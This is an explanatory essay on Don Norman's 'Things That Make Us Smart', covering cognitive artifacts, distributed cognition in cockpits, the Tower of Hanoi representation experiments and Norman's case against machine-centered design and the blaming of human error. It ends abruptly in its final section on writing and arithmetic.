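# Don Norman's "Things That Make Us Smart" and the case for human-centered technology

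## The book, its author and its basic terms

Don Norman's *Things That Make Us Smart* (1993) is a book about how tools affect human thinking. Norman, an American cognitive scientist, argues that people owe much of their intelligence to things they have invented, such as writing and arithmetic. He also argues that much modern technology serves people badly because its designers started from the machine and left the users to adapt. The subtitle, *Defending Human Attributes in the Age of the Machine*, refers to this second claim. Norman wrote for general readers, and the machines he criticized were those of the time, such as voice-mail systems, office computers and post-office stamp dispensers. Artificial intelligence has since begun to do a good part of the thinking itself, and Norman was still writing about the subject as late as July 2026, in the essay "Beyond Human Categories."

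### Norman and his books

Norman was an engineer before he was a psychologist. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from MIT (1957), followed by a master's in the same subject (1959) and a doctorate in mathematical psychology (1962) from the University of Pennsylvania. He saw psychology as a continuation of that work, telling the San Diego Reader for its 1994 profile *Don Norman and The Psychology of Everyday Things* that he had simply moved on to "the human computer". In 1966 he joined the University of California, San Diego, where he studied memory and attention. In the early 1980s he also worked as a consultant on the operators of nuclear power plants, where a confusing control-room display can do serious harm. In 1988 he became the founding chair of the university's department of cognitive science, the field in which psychologists, computer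 scientists, linguists, anthropologists and philosophers study thinking together.

Norman resigned from the university in the fall of 1992, while he was writing *Things That Make Us Smart*, and joined Apple as an Apple Fellow. By then he had come to find much academic work irrelevant to ordinary life, and he told the San Diego Reader that he wanted to work on products rather than research. In the book's preface, he calls the move a test of whether human-centered design, which starts from what people need and do well, can survive in business.

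The book is the fourth in a series. *User Centered System Design* (1986), which Norman edited with Stephen Draper, was a collection for researchers on how people use computers. *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988), more familiar under its paperback title, *The Design of Everyday Things*, made him known outside the university with its examples of doors that people push when they should pull and stoves whose knobs do not match their burners. *Turn Signals Are the Facial Expressions of Automobiles* (1992) is a lighter book of essays. In *Things That Make Us Smart*, Norman turned from household objects to the tools people think with, especially electronic ones.

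The book has ten chapters. In the first, Norman makes the case for human-centered technology. The next four are about psychology: two modes of thought, the power of symbols, the fit between a tool and its user, and the human mind itself. Chapters six and seven are about how people share thinking with their tools and colleagues, and how they arrange things so they can find them again. The last three cover the poor record of technological prediction, the difference between rigid and flexible technology, and how a technology makes some activities easier than others.

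Catalogs differ on whether *Things That Make Us Smart* came out in 1993 or 1994. Addison-Wesley published the hardcover in 1993, in May according to Publishers Weekly's review. By 13 June 1993, Robert Jacobson had announced in the online posting *Toward Human-Centered Design* that an excerpt would appear in the July issue of MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. The paperback followed in April 1994. Norman's own web page for the book gives that year, which probably explains why the later date keeps appearing.

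### Smart and stupid

Norman opens with a double thesis: technology can make us smart, and it can make us stupid.

Norman writes in *The Power of Representation*, the book's third chapter, that the power of the unaided mind is "highly overrated". He points to stage performers who memorize the names of everyone in the room or work out the cube root of the serial number on a banknote. Audiences clap because hardly anyone can do this, and the performers need years of practice. Everyone else gets the same results with a pencil, a pocket calculator or a printed calendar, without finding it remarkable. On this view, the real human talent is inventing ways around the limits of the brain.

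Norman goes further and says that societies without writing have not developed advanced mathematics, science or extensive commercial records because they cannot do so without artificial aids. He gives this claim a single paragraph and little evidence, and it is too sweeping as stated. The Inca state ran a large administration without writing and kept its accounts on knotted cords. Those cords are also an invented aid, so the example counts against Norman's claim about writing but not against his wider thesis about tools.

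Television is Norman's example of technology that can make people stupid. It can bring distant events into the living room, but it can also hold people in front of a screen for hours with entertainment that calls for no thought. His criticism is close to that of Jerry Mander, a former advertising executive who argued for abolishing television in *Four Arguments for the Elimination of Television* (1978) and wanted to abolish a good deal of other technology as well. Norman disagrees with that remedy. He told the San Diego Reader that most people who write about technology and society are against it, whereas "I really like technology". Mander held that television's harm lies in the nature of the technology, in which case no redesign can cure it and abolishing it is a reasonable proposal. Norman's whole program depends on most of the harm usually coming from designers' choices, which other designers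 can make differently. He does not treat technology as harmless in itself, though, and his last chapter is titled "Technology Is Not Neutral".

### Artifacts and two modes of thought

Norman uses "artifact" to mean anything people have invented to improve thought or action. An artifact may be physical, like a hammer or a sheet of paper, or mental, like the procedure for long division, which people memorize but which somebody had to invent.

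A cognitive artifact is an artifact that aids thought, as opposed to making people stronger, faster or more comfortable. A shopping list is one, and so is a rhyme for remembering how many days each month has. In 1991 Norman had defined the term more technically, in a passage quoted in EduTech Wiki's entry *Cognitive artifact*, as an artificial device that maintains, displays or operates upon information, serves "a representational function" and affects how well people think. "Representational" means that the device holds symbols that stand for something else, as the words on the list stand for the groceries. The wiki's examples include a string tied around a finger, which conveys only that there is something to remember. The word "device" in the 1991 definition suggests a physical object, but the book's use of the term plainly includes mental inventions such as the rhyme.

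Norman divides thinking into two modes to explain how these tools affect the people who use them. Experiential cognition is perceiving and reacting without effort. A driver who glances at the fuel gauge and sees that the tank is nearly empty is thinking experientially, and so is an expert who responds to a familiar situation without deliberating. Reflective cognition is slow and effortful, and includes comparing, questioning and planning. The same driver is thinking reflectively when deciding whether to fill up now or risk waiting until the next town, where fuel may be cheaper. Norman accepts that the two modes can mix, and he does not present them as a complete theory of the mind. He also does not rank one above the other, since people need experiential cognition to drive a car and reflective cognition to come up with new ideas.

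Norman divides artifacts the same way. He counts telescopes, films and fuel gauges as experiential artifacts because they let people perceive things they otherwise couldn't. Reflective artifacts let people temporarily ignore the world and work with symbols of it, as an architect does with a floor plan.

### When the tool and the task do not match

Trouble comes when a tool puts its user into the wrong mode for the job. It can happen in either direction.

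The clearest case of needless reflection is a medical prescription that Norman takes from the psychologist Ruth Day. An 81-year-old man, home from the hospital after a mild stroke, had a list of six drugs. Each line named a drug and its dose, such as one tablet three times a day, one every morning, one before meals and at bedtime, or one every 12 hours. The list is neat and accurate, and it suits the doctor, who thinks drug by drug. But the patient needs to know which pills to take at a particular time, such as noon, and to work that out he has to read all six lines and turn each phrase into hours of the day. The man was still working full time and wanted badly to get well, but he could not keep track of what to take or what he had already taken.

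Day's remedy was a grid with the drugs down the side and the times of day across the top. To find out how many pills to take at lunch, the patient looks down the lunch column and counts. The grid contains the same medical information as the list, but the patient can see the answer instead of having to work it out. In Day's experiments, people found the grid easier than the list and read it more accurately. The problem is common. Norman cites surveys in which between 10 and 30 percent of people could not work out how much medicine they should take. He also cites a study in which arthritis patients wrote down their daily doses with the bottles in front of them and no time limit. They got about 14 percent wrong on average, and those on seven or more doses a day got slightly over 30 percent wrong. Pill boxes with a compartment for each time of day did not solve the problem. One patient loaded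 a box with twice the right amount, and a box that people mostly filled correctly took them more than nine minutes. Patients still have to interpret the prescription before they can fill a box, and that is the hard part.

Norman's other example is the *Official Airline Guide*, a printed timetable that American business travelers relied on. Someone flying from San Diego to London who wants to land late in the day can scan the arrival column and pick the flight that gets in at 8:30 in the evening. The column doesn't show that this flight takes almost three hours longer than the alternatives. To find that out, the traveler has to subtract one clock time from another across two dates and several time zones. Drawing the flights as lines from a common starting point makes the longer one easy to spot. Norman still advises the publishers to keep their table. A format is wrong only for a particular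 person's task, and the publishers have a different task from the traveler. They have to fit a vast number of flights onto some fifteen hundred pages of tiny print, and the drawing takes up far more room.

A tool fails in the opposite way when it lets people merely experience something they ought to think about. The oldest complaint of this kind is Socrates' objection, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, that a written text can only repeat the same words when questioned. Norman takes him to be worried that people would read passively, without questioning the text. Norman replies that readers in the later Middle Ages did question texts, which Socrates had thought impossible. They read aloud, stopped to puzzle over the text and its marginal comments, looked for hidden meanings and debated them with whoever was listening. Norman says "the fault lies with the reader" if people today race through a book without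 questioning it.

This seems slightly inconsistent with the prescription example, where Norman refuses to blame the patient. The two judgments are compatible if an artifact makes one mode easier without forcing it. A book lets readers stop at any line for as long as they like, so those who never stop are themselves at fault. The list of six drugs is hard for a sick person to use, so the fault is not the patient's. By that standard broadcast television is worse than a book, because it runs at its own speed and a viewer who pauses to think misses what comes next. Norman has a similar complaint about classrooms. The reviewer for Publishers Weekly noted that he faults multimedia teaching for gimmickry. A lively presentation can make pupils feel they have understood something when they have only watched it.

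### Augmentation before Norman

The Kirkus reviewer liked the book but remarked, fairly, that its division of talents between people and machines was hardly new.

Augmentation, the use of technology to extend what people can do while they go on doing the work, was a three-decade-old idea when Norman's book appeared. In the summer of 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He admitted that this was a sample of one. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) he proposed that computers take over such chores while people set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results. He contrasted this partnership with automation, in which the machine replaces the worker and the people who remain do whatever proved too hard to automate. He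 did not expect the partnership to last forever, conceding that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does, but he said the interim could be 10 years or 500. Douglas Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), treated the person and the aids they use as one system. He imagined an architect designing a building on a computer screen while the machine, his "clerk", works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart's four means of augmentation were artifacts (by which he meant only physical objects), language, methods of working, and the training people need to use the other three. Norman's mental artifacts cover much of what Engelbart put under language and method.

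Norman knew this line of work well, and from 1989 to 1994 he sat on a National Research Council committee on the augmentation of human intellectual functioning. He adds a psychological account of why some tools help and others do not. Licklider discusses mostly technical obstacles, such as the cost of computer time, the size of memories and the gap between human and machine languages. But he also noted in his diary that after he had spent hours plotting graphs, "the relations were obvious at once". He concluded that a machine should do the plotting, but he did not pursue why the graphs made the relations obvious. Norman's explanation is that a graph lets readers compare values by eye, without effort. Designers can use the same reasoning to recognize when a graph is the wrong choice. For example, a traveler who needs to know that the plane leaves at 11:31 is better off with the printed number.

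## Cognitive artifacts and distributed cognition

To explain why a graph or a table helps, Norman starts with representation, which lets people reason with symbols instead of the things they stand for. In his example, Henri uses objects at hand to tell friends about a car accident. One pencil is his car, a paper clip is the dog that ran into the road, and a second pencil is the car he skidded into. The friends can follow the collision and move a pencil to try out what Henri might have done instead. It doesn't matter that the pencils look nothing like cars, because the friends only need to know where everything was.

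### The game of 15

The choice of symbols can make the same problem hard or easy. Norman shows this with a game in which two players take turns picking digits from 1 to 9. Each digit can be picked only once, and the first player to hold three digits that add to 15 wins. Suppose A has 8, 4 and 5, B has 2 and 3, and it is B's turn.

B has to check each pair in A's hand. The 8 and 4 make 12 and need a 3, and the 8 and 5 make 13 and need a 2, but B already holds both. The 4 and 5 make 9 and need a 6, which is still free. B cannot win on this turn, since 2 and 3 would need a 10, so B must take the 6 before A does. Each sum is easy, but the players have to remember who holds what while they add.

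Now put the nine digits in a square:

| 4 (A) | 3 (B) | 8 (A) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 5 (A) | 1 |
| 2 (B) | 7 | 6 |

All eight rows, columns and diagonals add up to 15. There are exactly eight ways to choose three different digits from 1 to 9 that sum to 15, so every winning hand is a line in the square, and the game of 15 is equivalent to tic-tac-toe. Anyone who knows tic-tac-toe can see that A is about to complete a diagonal and that B has to block the bottom right corner, which is the 6. They can also easily see that the 6 gives B a threat along the bottom row, which B could easily miss while doing sums.

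Norman says the arithmetic version is easier for a computer, because a program playing on the board would have to work out geometrically whether three marks lie in a straight line. He concludes that people and computers have complementary powers. The example only weakly supports that conclusion, because a programmer can store the eight winning lines as a list, and computers have since become good at recognizing what is in a picture. But the square helps a human player regardless of what computers can do.

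A new representation often makes one job easier and another harder. Roman numerals are very hard to multiply, but Norman argues that they are easier to add than Arabic ones. A person can add 306 and 238 by writing CCCVI and CCXXXVIII together, sorting the letters, and then replacing five Cs with a D and two Vs with an X, without having to know that 6 plus 8 is 14. The result is DXXXXIIII, or 544 (the early Romans wrote 4 as IIII).

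### Two design principles

Norman draws two principles from cases like these. According to the naturalness principle, a representation helps people see an answer without effort when its properties match those of the thing it represents. Tally marks do this because more items make a longer row. According to the perceptual principle, designers should prefer spatial and perceptual representations to others, but only if the layout corresponds naturally to the real thing.

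Norman applies the naturalness principle to a newspaper map of radon, a radioactive gas, in American homes. The newspaper gave each range of percentages an arbitrary shading pattern, so readers had to keep checking the legend to see which pattern meant more. Norman redrew the map with denser shading for higher percentages, so readers could spot the worst areas at a glance.

The condition in the perceptual principle matters because a drawing can also be hard to use. Norman first drew the flights to London as lines that each started at the flight's departure time, and their lengths were hard to compare until he lined up the starting points.

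Perception seems to play a part even when people work with digits. Psychologists found that people take slightly longer to pick the larger number from 284 and 312 than from 284 and 912, although both answers feel immediate. In Norman's account, people first turn the digits into something like lengths, and similar lengths are harder to tell apart.

The pill table that Ruth Day designed for the stroke patient works the same way. Day tested people by asking which pills to take at noon, and how many of each to pack when leaving home in the afternoon and returning at breakfast the next day. Norman divides answering into finding the relevant information and computing the answer from it, and the table makes both easier. It still suits the doctor, who can check a single drug by looking along its row.

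This account leaves out that the patient's task is easier partly because someone else has already done some of the thinking. The patient's list gave Coumadin, a blood thinner, as one tablet a day, without a time. Whoever turns the list into a table with a column for each time of day must choose a time for that tablet, and must also convert "every 12 hours" and "before meals" into columns.

### The system view and the personal view

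Whether the table makes the patient smarter, when somebody else did part of the thinking, depends on how we judge the tool. Norman separated two ways of doing this in a 1991 chapter, "Cognitive Artifacts". Heersmink (2015) explains them with a pilot's checklist in *Extended mind and cognitive enhancement*. In the system view, the pilot and checklist together have a better memory than the pilot alone because they make fewer mistakes. In the personal view, which covers only what the pilot has to do, the pilot's memory is no better, but the task has changed from recalling the items to reading them off a list.

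Both views are correct. An airline needs the system view when deciding whether to require checklists, and the personal view when deciding how to train pilots or asking what would happen if the checklist went missing. The title *Things That Make Us Smart* fits the system view much better.

### How a cockpit remembers

Distributed cognition is the view that thinking is often done by a system of people and tools together. Edwin Hutchins, who worked with Norman at the University of California, San Diego, studied such systems on the bridge of a ship, in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), and in airline cockpits. In *Distributed Cognition* (2000), Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh base the view on two principles. Researchers should study everything that works together on a task as one unit, even if that includes several people and their equipment. They should also count events outside the head as cognitive,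 such as handling objects and passing information from one person to another.

Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* follows the crew of an MD-80, a mid-sized jet, as they slow down to land. The wings suit fast flight, so at lower speeds the crew has to extend slats and flaps, movable parts that enlarge the wing. Each setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the plane's weight. A plane that flies too slowly for its setting may stall and lose height, but extending the flaps at too high a speed puts a heavy load on them. The crew therefore needs the right set of speeds for that day's weight while busy with many other tasks.

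The pilots prepare 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the workload is still light. The pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from an instrument and opens a booklet of cards to the page for that weight. For 122,000 pounds, the minimum speed is 227 knots with the slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats out, and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees. The landing speed is 128 knots. The pilot puts the card where both of them can see it, reads the speeds aloud, and slides four small markers called "speed bugs" to those speeds on the rim of the airspeed dial. The pilot who is flying reads the speeds back and sets the bugs on a second dial.

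As the plane slows, the needle moves back around the dial toward the first bug. When it gets close, the pilot flying calls for the next flap setting, and the other pilot checks the speed and moves the flap handle to the matching label. The needle then approaches the next bug. By this stage neither pilot has to recall or even read the number 227.

On final approach the pilots use another marker, an orange one set to the target speed. Its base is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points at any part of it, the plane is within five knots of the target. The engineers chose the width for a different reason, to keep the marker from hiding too much of the scale.

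Hutchins attributes memory for the speeds to the cockpit and concludes that the bugs do not help the pilots themselves remember them. The pilots have a different task, which is to judge whether a needle is near a marker. They still have to remember which flap setting goes with which bug. This applies what Norman calls the "personal view" to a crew of two.

Hutchins is a pilot and had observed more than 100 flights, but his account is a simplified description of standard procedure. It explains how crews do the job, but it has no comparison group and doesn't measure how many errors the speed bugs prevent. Designers can still use such an analysis to identify what a new display must preserve. Hollan and colleagues report that pilots rarely think of airspeed as a number and instead judge it from positions on the dial. When manufacturers replaced the round dial with a digital strip, they unintentionally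 removed the features pilots had been using. For the 737-700, Boeing went back to the old dial, drawn on a screen.

### Rules in the head and rules in the objects

Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, tested what happens when part of a task is built into the objects instead of held in the head. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player rearranges three pieces of different sizes among three places. The rules of their version allow the player to move only one piece at a time, put a piece only where it will be the largest, and take only the largest piece from any place.

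Eighteen students each solved the puzzle in three forms, in random order, playing a waitress who serves customers with one hand. With oranges on plates, only memory kept players from breaking the rules, so the students had to learn all three. The "donuts" were rings stacked on poles. A player cannot reach a ring that has another on top of it, so the students did not have to learn the rule about which piece to take. They did not need that rule with full cups of coffee either, and placing a small cup on a larger one would spill the coffee, so they had only one rule to learn.

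| Version | Rules to memorize | Rules the objects impose | Games in which the smallest piece reached its goal first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oranges | 3 | 0 | 11 of 18 |
| Donuts | 2 | 1 | 10 of 18 |
| Coffee | 1 | 2 | 16 of 18 |

The students needed less time and fewer moves, and made fewer errors, as more of the rules were built into the objects. The difference between oranges and coffee was statistically significant on all three measures, but the difference between donuts and coffee was not significant on any. Zhang and Norman suggest that performance improved because players can check a rule by looking, which leaves more of their memory free for planning, and because the cups make it easier to see a good strategy, getting the smallest piece to its goal first.

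Every error broke a memorized rule rather than one the objects imposed. This is unsurprising for the donuts, since a player can't take a ring from under another one. The coffee result is more telling because a player could have put a small cup on a larger one and spilled the coffee, but nobody did. After the games, few of the students could say what the unstated rules were, so in terms of the personal view, they had obeyed rules without learning them.

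The benefit depends on keeping the puzzle the same. In another experiment with 24 students, Zhang and Norman kept one memorized rule and added rules that the objects imposed. The students made no errors, but each added rule closed off some routes to the solution, so they took longer per necessary move.

A further experiment, with 36 students and nine versions of the puzzle, partly supported the perceptual principle. Zhang and Norman used size, color or position to show each piece's rank and state. Students were faster and made fewer errors with position than with size or color. The researchers had also expected size to show rank better than color, because people can see which piece is larger but have to memorize that red outranks green. But they found no significant difference between the two. They suggest that an order of three colors is too easy to learn for the memorizing to matter. If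 so, moving information out of the head brings little benefit when the information is easy to remember.

### Whose thinking is it?

Even some researchers who share the general approach resist saying that a cockpit thinks. Roy Pea, writing in *Distributed cognitions* (1993), edited by Gavriel Salomon, prefers the phrase "distributed intelligence" because people, not designed objects, "do" cognition. He still holds that tools carry intelligence, in the sense that someone worked out a good method and built it into a thermometer or a yardstick for others to use. The cards in the cockpit fit that description because someone calculated the speeds long before the flight. Pea explicitly leaves computer programs aside.

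The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers make a bolder claim, often confused with distributed cognition, that tools can be part of a person's mind. In their 1998 paper on the extended mind, they imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook that he always carries. They argue that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because it does for him what other people's brains do for them. As Heersmink lists the conditions, Otto must be able to get at the information easily, rely on it, trust it, and have endorsed it in the past. Philosophers who reject the idea agree that notebooks and other tools matter a great deal to thinking, but deny that they are ever part of it.

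Clark and Chalmers start from one person and ask how far that person's mind extends. Hutchins starts from a task and asks how the people and tools involved get it done, so he doesn't need to treat a speed card as part of either pilot's mind. Norman's position is more modest still. In what he calls the personal view, Otto's memory is as bad as ever, and the notebook has replaced a remembering task with a reading task. This is enough for design because a designer can improve the notebook without settling where Otto's mind ends.

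### What the tools leave out and what they take away

Norman warns that people tend to ignore whatever a representation leaves out. When Henri's friend Marie moves a pencil to show how he should have avoided the dog, Henri adds another pencil for a car that had been in the way. Marie's advice seemed sound only because that car was missing from the model. The redrawn radon map has the same weakness. Norman deliberately left the states without data white, but white looks like the lowest value on the scale, so the Northwest appears to have hardly any radon. He argues that people mostly leave things out because they do not know how to represent them, and then come to treat them as unimportant. Better design can reduce the problem, for example by removing the names of the states without data, but it cannot eliminate it, because a representation that left nothing out would be as complicated as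 the thing itself.

Tools may also weaken the abilities they replace. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates passes on an older warning that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories and become forgetful. He also complains that a book cannot reply to questions, and Norman answers that medieval readers questioned their books anyway. Those readers are only a partial answer to the warning about memory. According to Norman, their training included techniques for memorizing what they read, so writing need not destroy memory if teachers keep training it, but without such training the worry is reasonable. Hutchins (1999), in the encyclopedia entry *Cognitive Artifacts*, notes that people tend to develop the skills they use with a tool, while the skills it displaces may waste away.

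The complexity scientist David Krakauer classifies tools by the skill their users keep without them. People who practice on an abacus for long enough can calculate on an imagined one, whereas using a calculator makes people no better at arithmetic and possibly worse. By this test, the square of digits is like an abacus, since a player who memorizes it can win at the game of 15 without pencil or paper. The coffee cups are closer to a calculator, because few of the students could state the rules afterwards.

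Losing a skill matters more when people need it to notice that the tool is wrong. A patient with a good pill table has no reason to practice decoding prescriptions. But if a crew opens the booklet at the wrong weight, all the bugs will be wrong together, and comparing the two dials won't reveal the mistake. The pilots can still catch it by checking the weight on the card against the weight on the instrument panel. Hutchins notes that they may also compare the speeds with those they remember as typical for a plane of that weight.

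## The argument against machine-centered technology

Norman blames much bad design on an attitude he calls machine-centered. He found it summed up in a slogan of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair, "Science Finds, Industry Applies, Man Conforms."

The slogan is authentic, but accounts differ on its standing and wording. The Encyclopedia of Chicago calls it the fair's unofficial motto and traces it to the Hall of Science, which scientists had requested in exchange for helping to formulate the fair's philosophy. According to the encyclopedia article *World's Fairs 1933-1939*, it ran through the official guidebook. The Chicago Public Library's guide to the fair's records gives the ending as "Man Adapts", which sounds milder. The fair took place during the Great Depression, and the organizers probably meant to reassure people that science would bring prosperity if they went along with it.

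Norman's reversal is "People Propose, Science Studies, Technology Conforms." He calls it his motto for the 21st century on his web page *Human Centered Design*. At the top of that page he says it appears in the book's epilogue, and at the bottom he says it appears in the epigraph. A reader's summary, earthlingsoft's *318 words on Books* (2009), describes the two mottoes as facing each other at the book's opening, so Norman may have used his at both the beginning and the end.

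By "people propose" Norman means that human needs should come before any decision about what to build. "Science studies" means that researchers should find out how people perceive, remember and work, whereas in the fair's motto science only supplied the discoveries. "Technology conforms" means that when a device does not fit its user, the designer changes the device.

### Two descriptions of the same people

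Norman contrasts two lists that compare people with machines in different ways. He reprinted both in *Being Analog*, a chapter of *The Invisible Computer* (1998), and credited the 1993 book.

| View | People | Machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-centered | Vague | Precise |
| Machine-centered | Disorganized | Orderly |
| Machine-centered | Distractible | Undistractible |
| Machine-centered | Emotional | Unemotional |
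| Machine-centered | Illogical | Logical |
| Human-centered | Creative | Unoriginal |
| Human-centered | Compliant | Rigid |
| Human-centered | Attentive to change | Insensitive to change |
| Human-centered | Resourceful | Unimaginative |

"Compliant" here means flexible, as when an engineer calls a material compliant because it gives under pressure. This virtue is awkward for Norman's argument, because flexible people adapt to rigid machines, which lets designers get away with building them.

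The lists do not match item by item. Distractibility and attentiveness to change are the same trait, but nothing in the second list corresponds to "emotional". The Kirkus Reviews critic, however, reports that Norman counts emotions among the things people are better at.

Norman calls the two views complementary and says we need both. People are good at qualitative judgment and can allow for special circumstances, while machines apply the same numerical rule every time. He likes his calculator because it does not work like his brain. He chooses the problem and the method, and it does the arithmetic without mistakes. In a passage quoted on Goodreads (*Things That Make Us Smart Quotes*), he says that person and machine together can be more powerful than either alone, "If we design things properly, that is." He complains that designers have mostly used the machine-centered view.

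### Four premises

Norman's case against machine-centered technology rests on four premises:

1. Engineers judge people by the virtues of machines, such as precision and consistency.
2. The traits that look like faults by that standard are strengths under another description.
3. "Human error" often shows that a design demanded machine-like behavior.
4. Social choices shape technology, so people can change it.

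If all four claims are true, designers who make people adapt to machines are doing avoidable harm, and they can't excuse it by saying technology had to be this way.

### The engineers' standard

Norman's main example of the machine standard is Frederick Taylor, whose book *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) guided factories around the world. Taylor broke each job into its basic motions, looked for "the one best way" to perform them, and wanted workers to stop thinking on the job because thinking slowed them down. Workers hated his methods, even though the methods required paying them more.

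The same standard appears in human factors engineering, the field that studies how people work with machines. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) quote the psychologist Paul Fitts, one of the field's founders, who wrote in 1951 of "the relative fallibility of a man to a machine". They conclude that the comparison has always been based on technological premises, so humans rarely compare well.

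But Fitts is also the best evidence against the premise. His 1951 report on air traffic control lists what people do better and what machines do better, which later engineers called the Fitts list. He credited people with recognizing patterns, improvising and exercising judgment, and machines with speed, force and routine repetition. Norman's human-centered list is similar and came four decades later. Hollnagel and Dekker also acknowledge that the field grew out of the idea that engineers could change machines to fit people, which is Norman's third clause.

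So the premise is too broad if it covers all engineers. But even a list that is generous to people may treat them as components. Fitts asked which functions should go to human operators and which to "machine elements", and employers then used training to bring the human component up to specification. Hollnagel and Dekker compare this to Procrustes, the innkeeper of Greek legend who stretched his guests or cut off parts of their legs to fit the bed.

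### When a fault is a strength

Norman's best example for the second premise is the trick question "How many animals of each type did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", although Noah had the ark. Norman says that listeners make conversation work by hearing what the speaker means and repairing small slips, which a machine-centered observer would call sloppy listening. Nobody is fooled if the name is Clinton, so the listeners aren't simply gullible.

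One objection is that a trait can be useful in conversation and dangerous elsewhere. Norman goes too far when he replies in *Being Analog* that accuracy and precision matter only because people have built a culture and machines that require them. The right dose of the blood thinner on the stroke patient's list depends on his body, whatever the culture. A better reply is that the patient should not have to supply the precision himself when a good pill table can do it for him.

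This reply treats the two lists as a guide to dividing up the work, and Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject that whole approach. (The acronym stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They object that using such lists means assuming a machine can take over one part of a job without changing the rest. In practice, automation changes the job, and people have to adapt their skills and routines. Designers should therefore ask how to make people and machines work well together.

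Hollnagel and Dekker give an example from heart bypass surgery, where anesthesia teams got a new system for monitoring patients. Before every operation, technicians had to plug in the cables, label each channel, zero the sensors, assign the channels to a window with a fixed scale and call up that window so that the team could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The teams came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to rebuild it each time. Asking whether a person or a computer is better at measuring blood pressure would not have revealed this extra work.

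Norman can answer this objection, because his personal view of artifacts already holds that a tool changes the task. But his two lists leave that idea out, and a designer could easily use them the way engineers used Fitts's. In the same year, Woods also co-wrote *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym* (Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues, 2002), which proposed an "Un-Fitts list" of how machines can extend human strengths and how people keep machines aligned with the real world. Norman's lists are more useful when read the same way, as a description of what people and machines need from each other.

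Lists of what people and machines do best also become outdated. The engineer Thomas Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, considers Fitts's list well out of date because machines now surpass people in many of the abilities at which Fitts said humans were better. Artificial intelligence raises the same problem for Norman's list.

### Who made the error?

According to the book, investigators blame human error for 75 percent of airline accidents. Norman thinks such a high share points to a fault in the system. If a noisy environment kept making equipment fail, engineers would build equipment that could tolerate the noise, but when people make mistakes, the usual response is what he calls "blame and train".

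Norman illustrates the argument with two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a repair crew disconnected a pump and hung tags on its controls to warn the operators. The tags covered another set of indicators, which helped keep the operators from recognizing the 1979 accident as it developed. In the second, a hospital technician noticed that a radiation machine was in the wrong mode and corrected the setting. The software did not register the correction because it was made so quickly, and the machine gave the patient a fatal overdose. The manufacturer argued in detail that this was impossible, and more patients died before anyone fixed the design.

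Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation may expand the problems of human operators instead of eliminating them. The work left to them, which Licklider had already noticed, includes watching a machine that is supposed to be more reliable than they are. Few people can stay alert for hours while nothing happens. Citing one of Norman's later essays, Experientia's *Why bad technology dominates our lives, according to Don Norman* reports that people who miss something often agree that they should have paid more attention.

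Still, the 75 percent figure is weak evidence. It counts investigators' verdicts, and it would rise if manufacturers made engines more reliable while pilots flew as well as before. One would therefore expect a high share of human error in a well-engineered airplane as well as in a badly designed one. The figure also leaves out the flights that pilots saved by improvising. And blaming the design only moves the error to another person. Norman concedes that the programmer of the radiation machine also erred, by failing to foresee one sequence of keystrokes among a great many.

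The stronger argument for Norman's premise is that retraining one technician protects only that technician's patients, and only until the lesson fades, while correcting the program protects every technician's patients. Training still matters, however. In the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, both the design and the decision not to train pilots were at fault. Boeing had added software that could push the nose down, partly so that the plane would handle like older 737s, and it insisted that pilots who knew those planes needed no new training. Hollnagel and Dekker point out that nobody had told the pilots the software existed.

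### Hard and soft technology

In his ninth chapter, Norman classifies technology as hard or soft by its effect on people, regardless of what it is made of. He writes, "Hard technology makes us subservient, soft technology puts us in charge" (quoted in Jon Dron's *Participation and Technique*, a chapter of *How Education Works*). Dron's examples are exam regulations, which are hard because candidates must do exactly what the rules prescribe, and a pencil, which is soft because its owner decides what to do with it.

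Norman thinks a technology's hardness depends largely on its design, and the fourth premise applies here. Technology is not neutral, but he writes in the book that the choice of course "really is up to us".

Dron objects that the same technology can be hard for one person and soft for another. University course software, for example, gives some teachers new possibilities and forces others to teach in a uniform way. Hard technology may also be good for people, as sewage systems are. Norman can accept both points if hardness depends on the person and the task, as it does for the printed airline timetable, which suits its publishers better than travelers. But then a designer cannot simply choose to make a technology soft for everyone.

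Norman himself later raised a bigger difficulty by arguing almost the opposite of "people propose." In *Technology First, Needs Last*, a 2010 column for the design magazine *Interactions*, he wrote that studying people helps to improve existing products but has played no part in the great breakthroughs. Engineers and tinkerers invented the airplane, the telephone and the computer because they could, he argued, and people came to need them only decades later.

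It is weaker evidence against the claim that people can change technology. Thomas Edison sold his phonograph as the start of the paperless office, but a competitor, Emile Berliner, saw that it was better suited to playing recorded music. Its purpose was still open after it had been invented. Even the fair's visitors and exhibitors did not simply conform. According to the publisher's account of Cheryl Ganz's history *The 1933 Chicago World's Fair*, African Americans, groups of working women and the fan dancer Sally Rand brought their own ideas of progress to the fair and influenced how it took shape. So people do have a choice, but often only after someone else has decided what to invent.

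### Where people did conform

Writing and arithmetic, the tools Norman admires most, are the hardest cases for his motto that technology should conform to people, because people were right to conform to these tools instead. Children take years to learn them, partly because numerals look nothing like the amounts they stand for.

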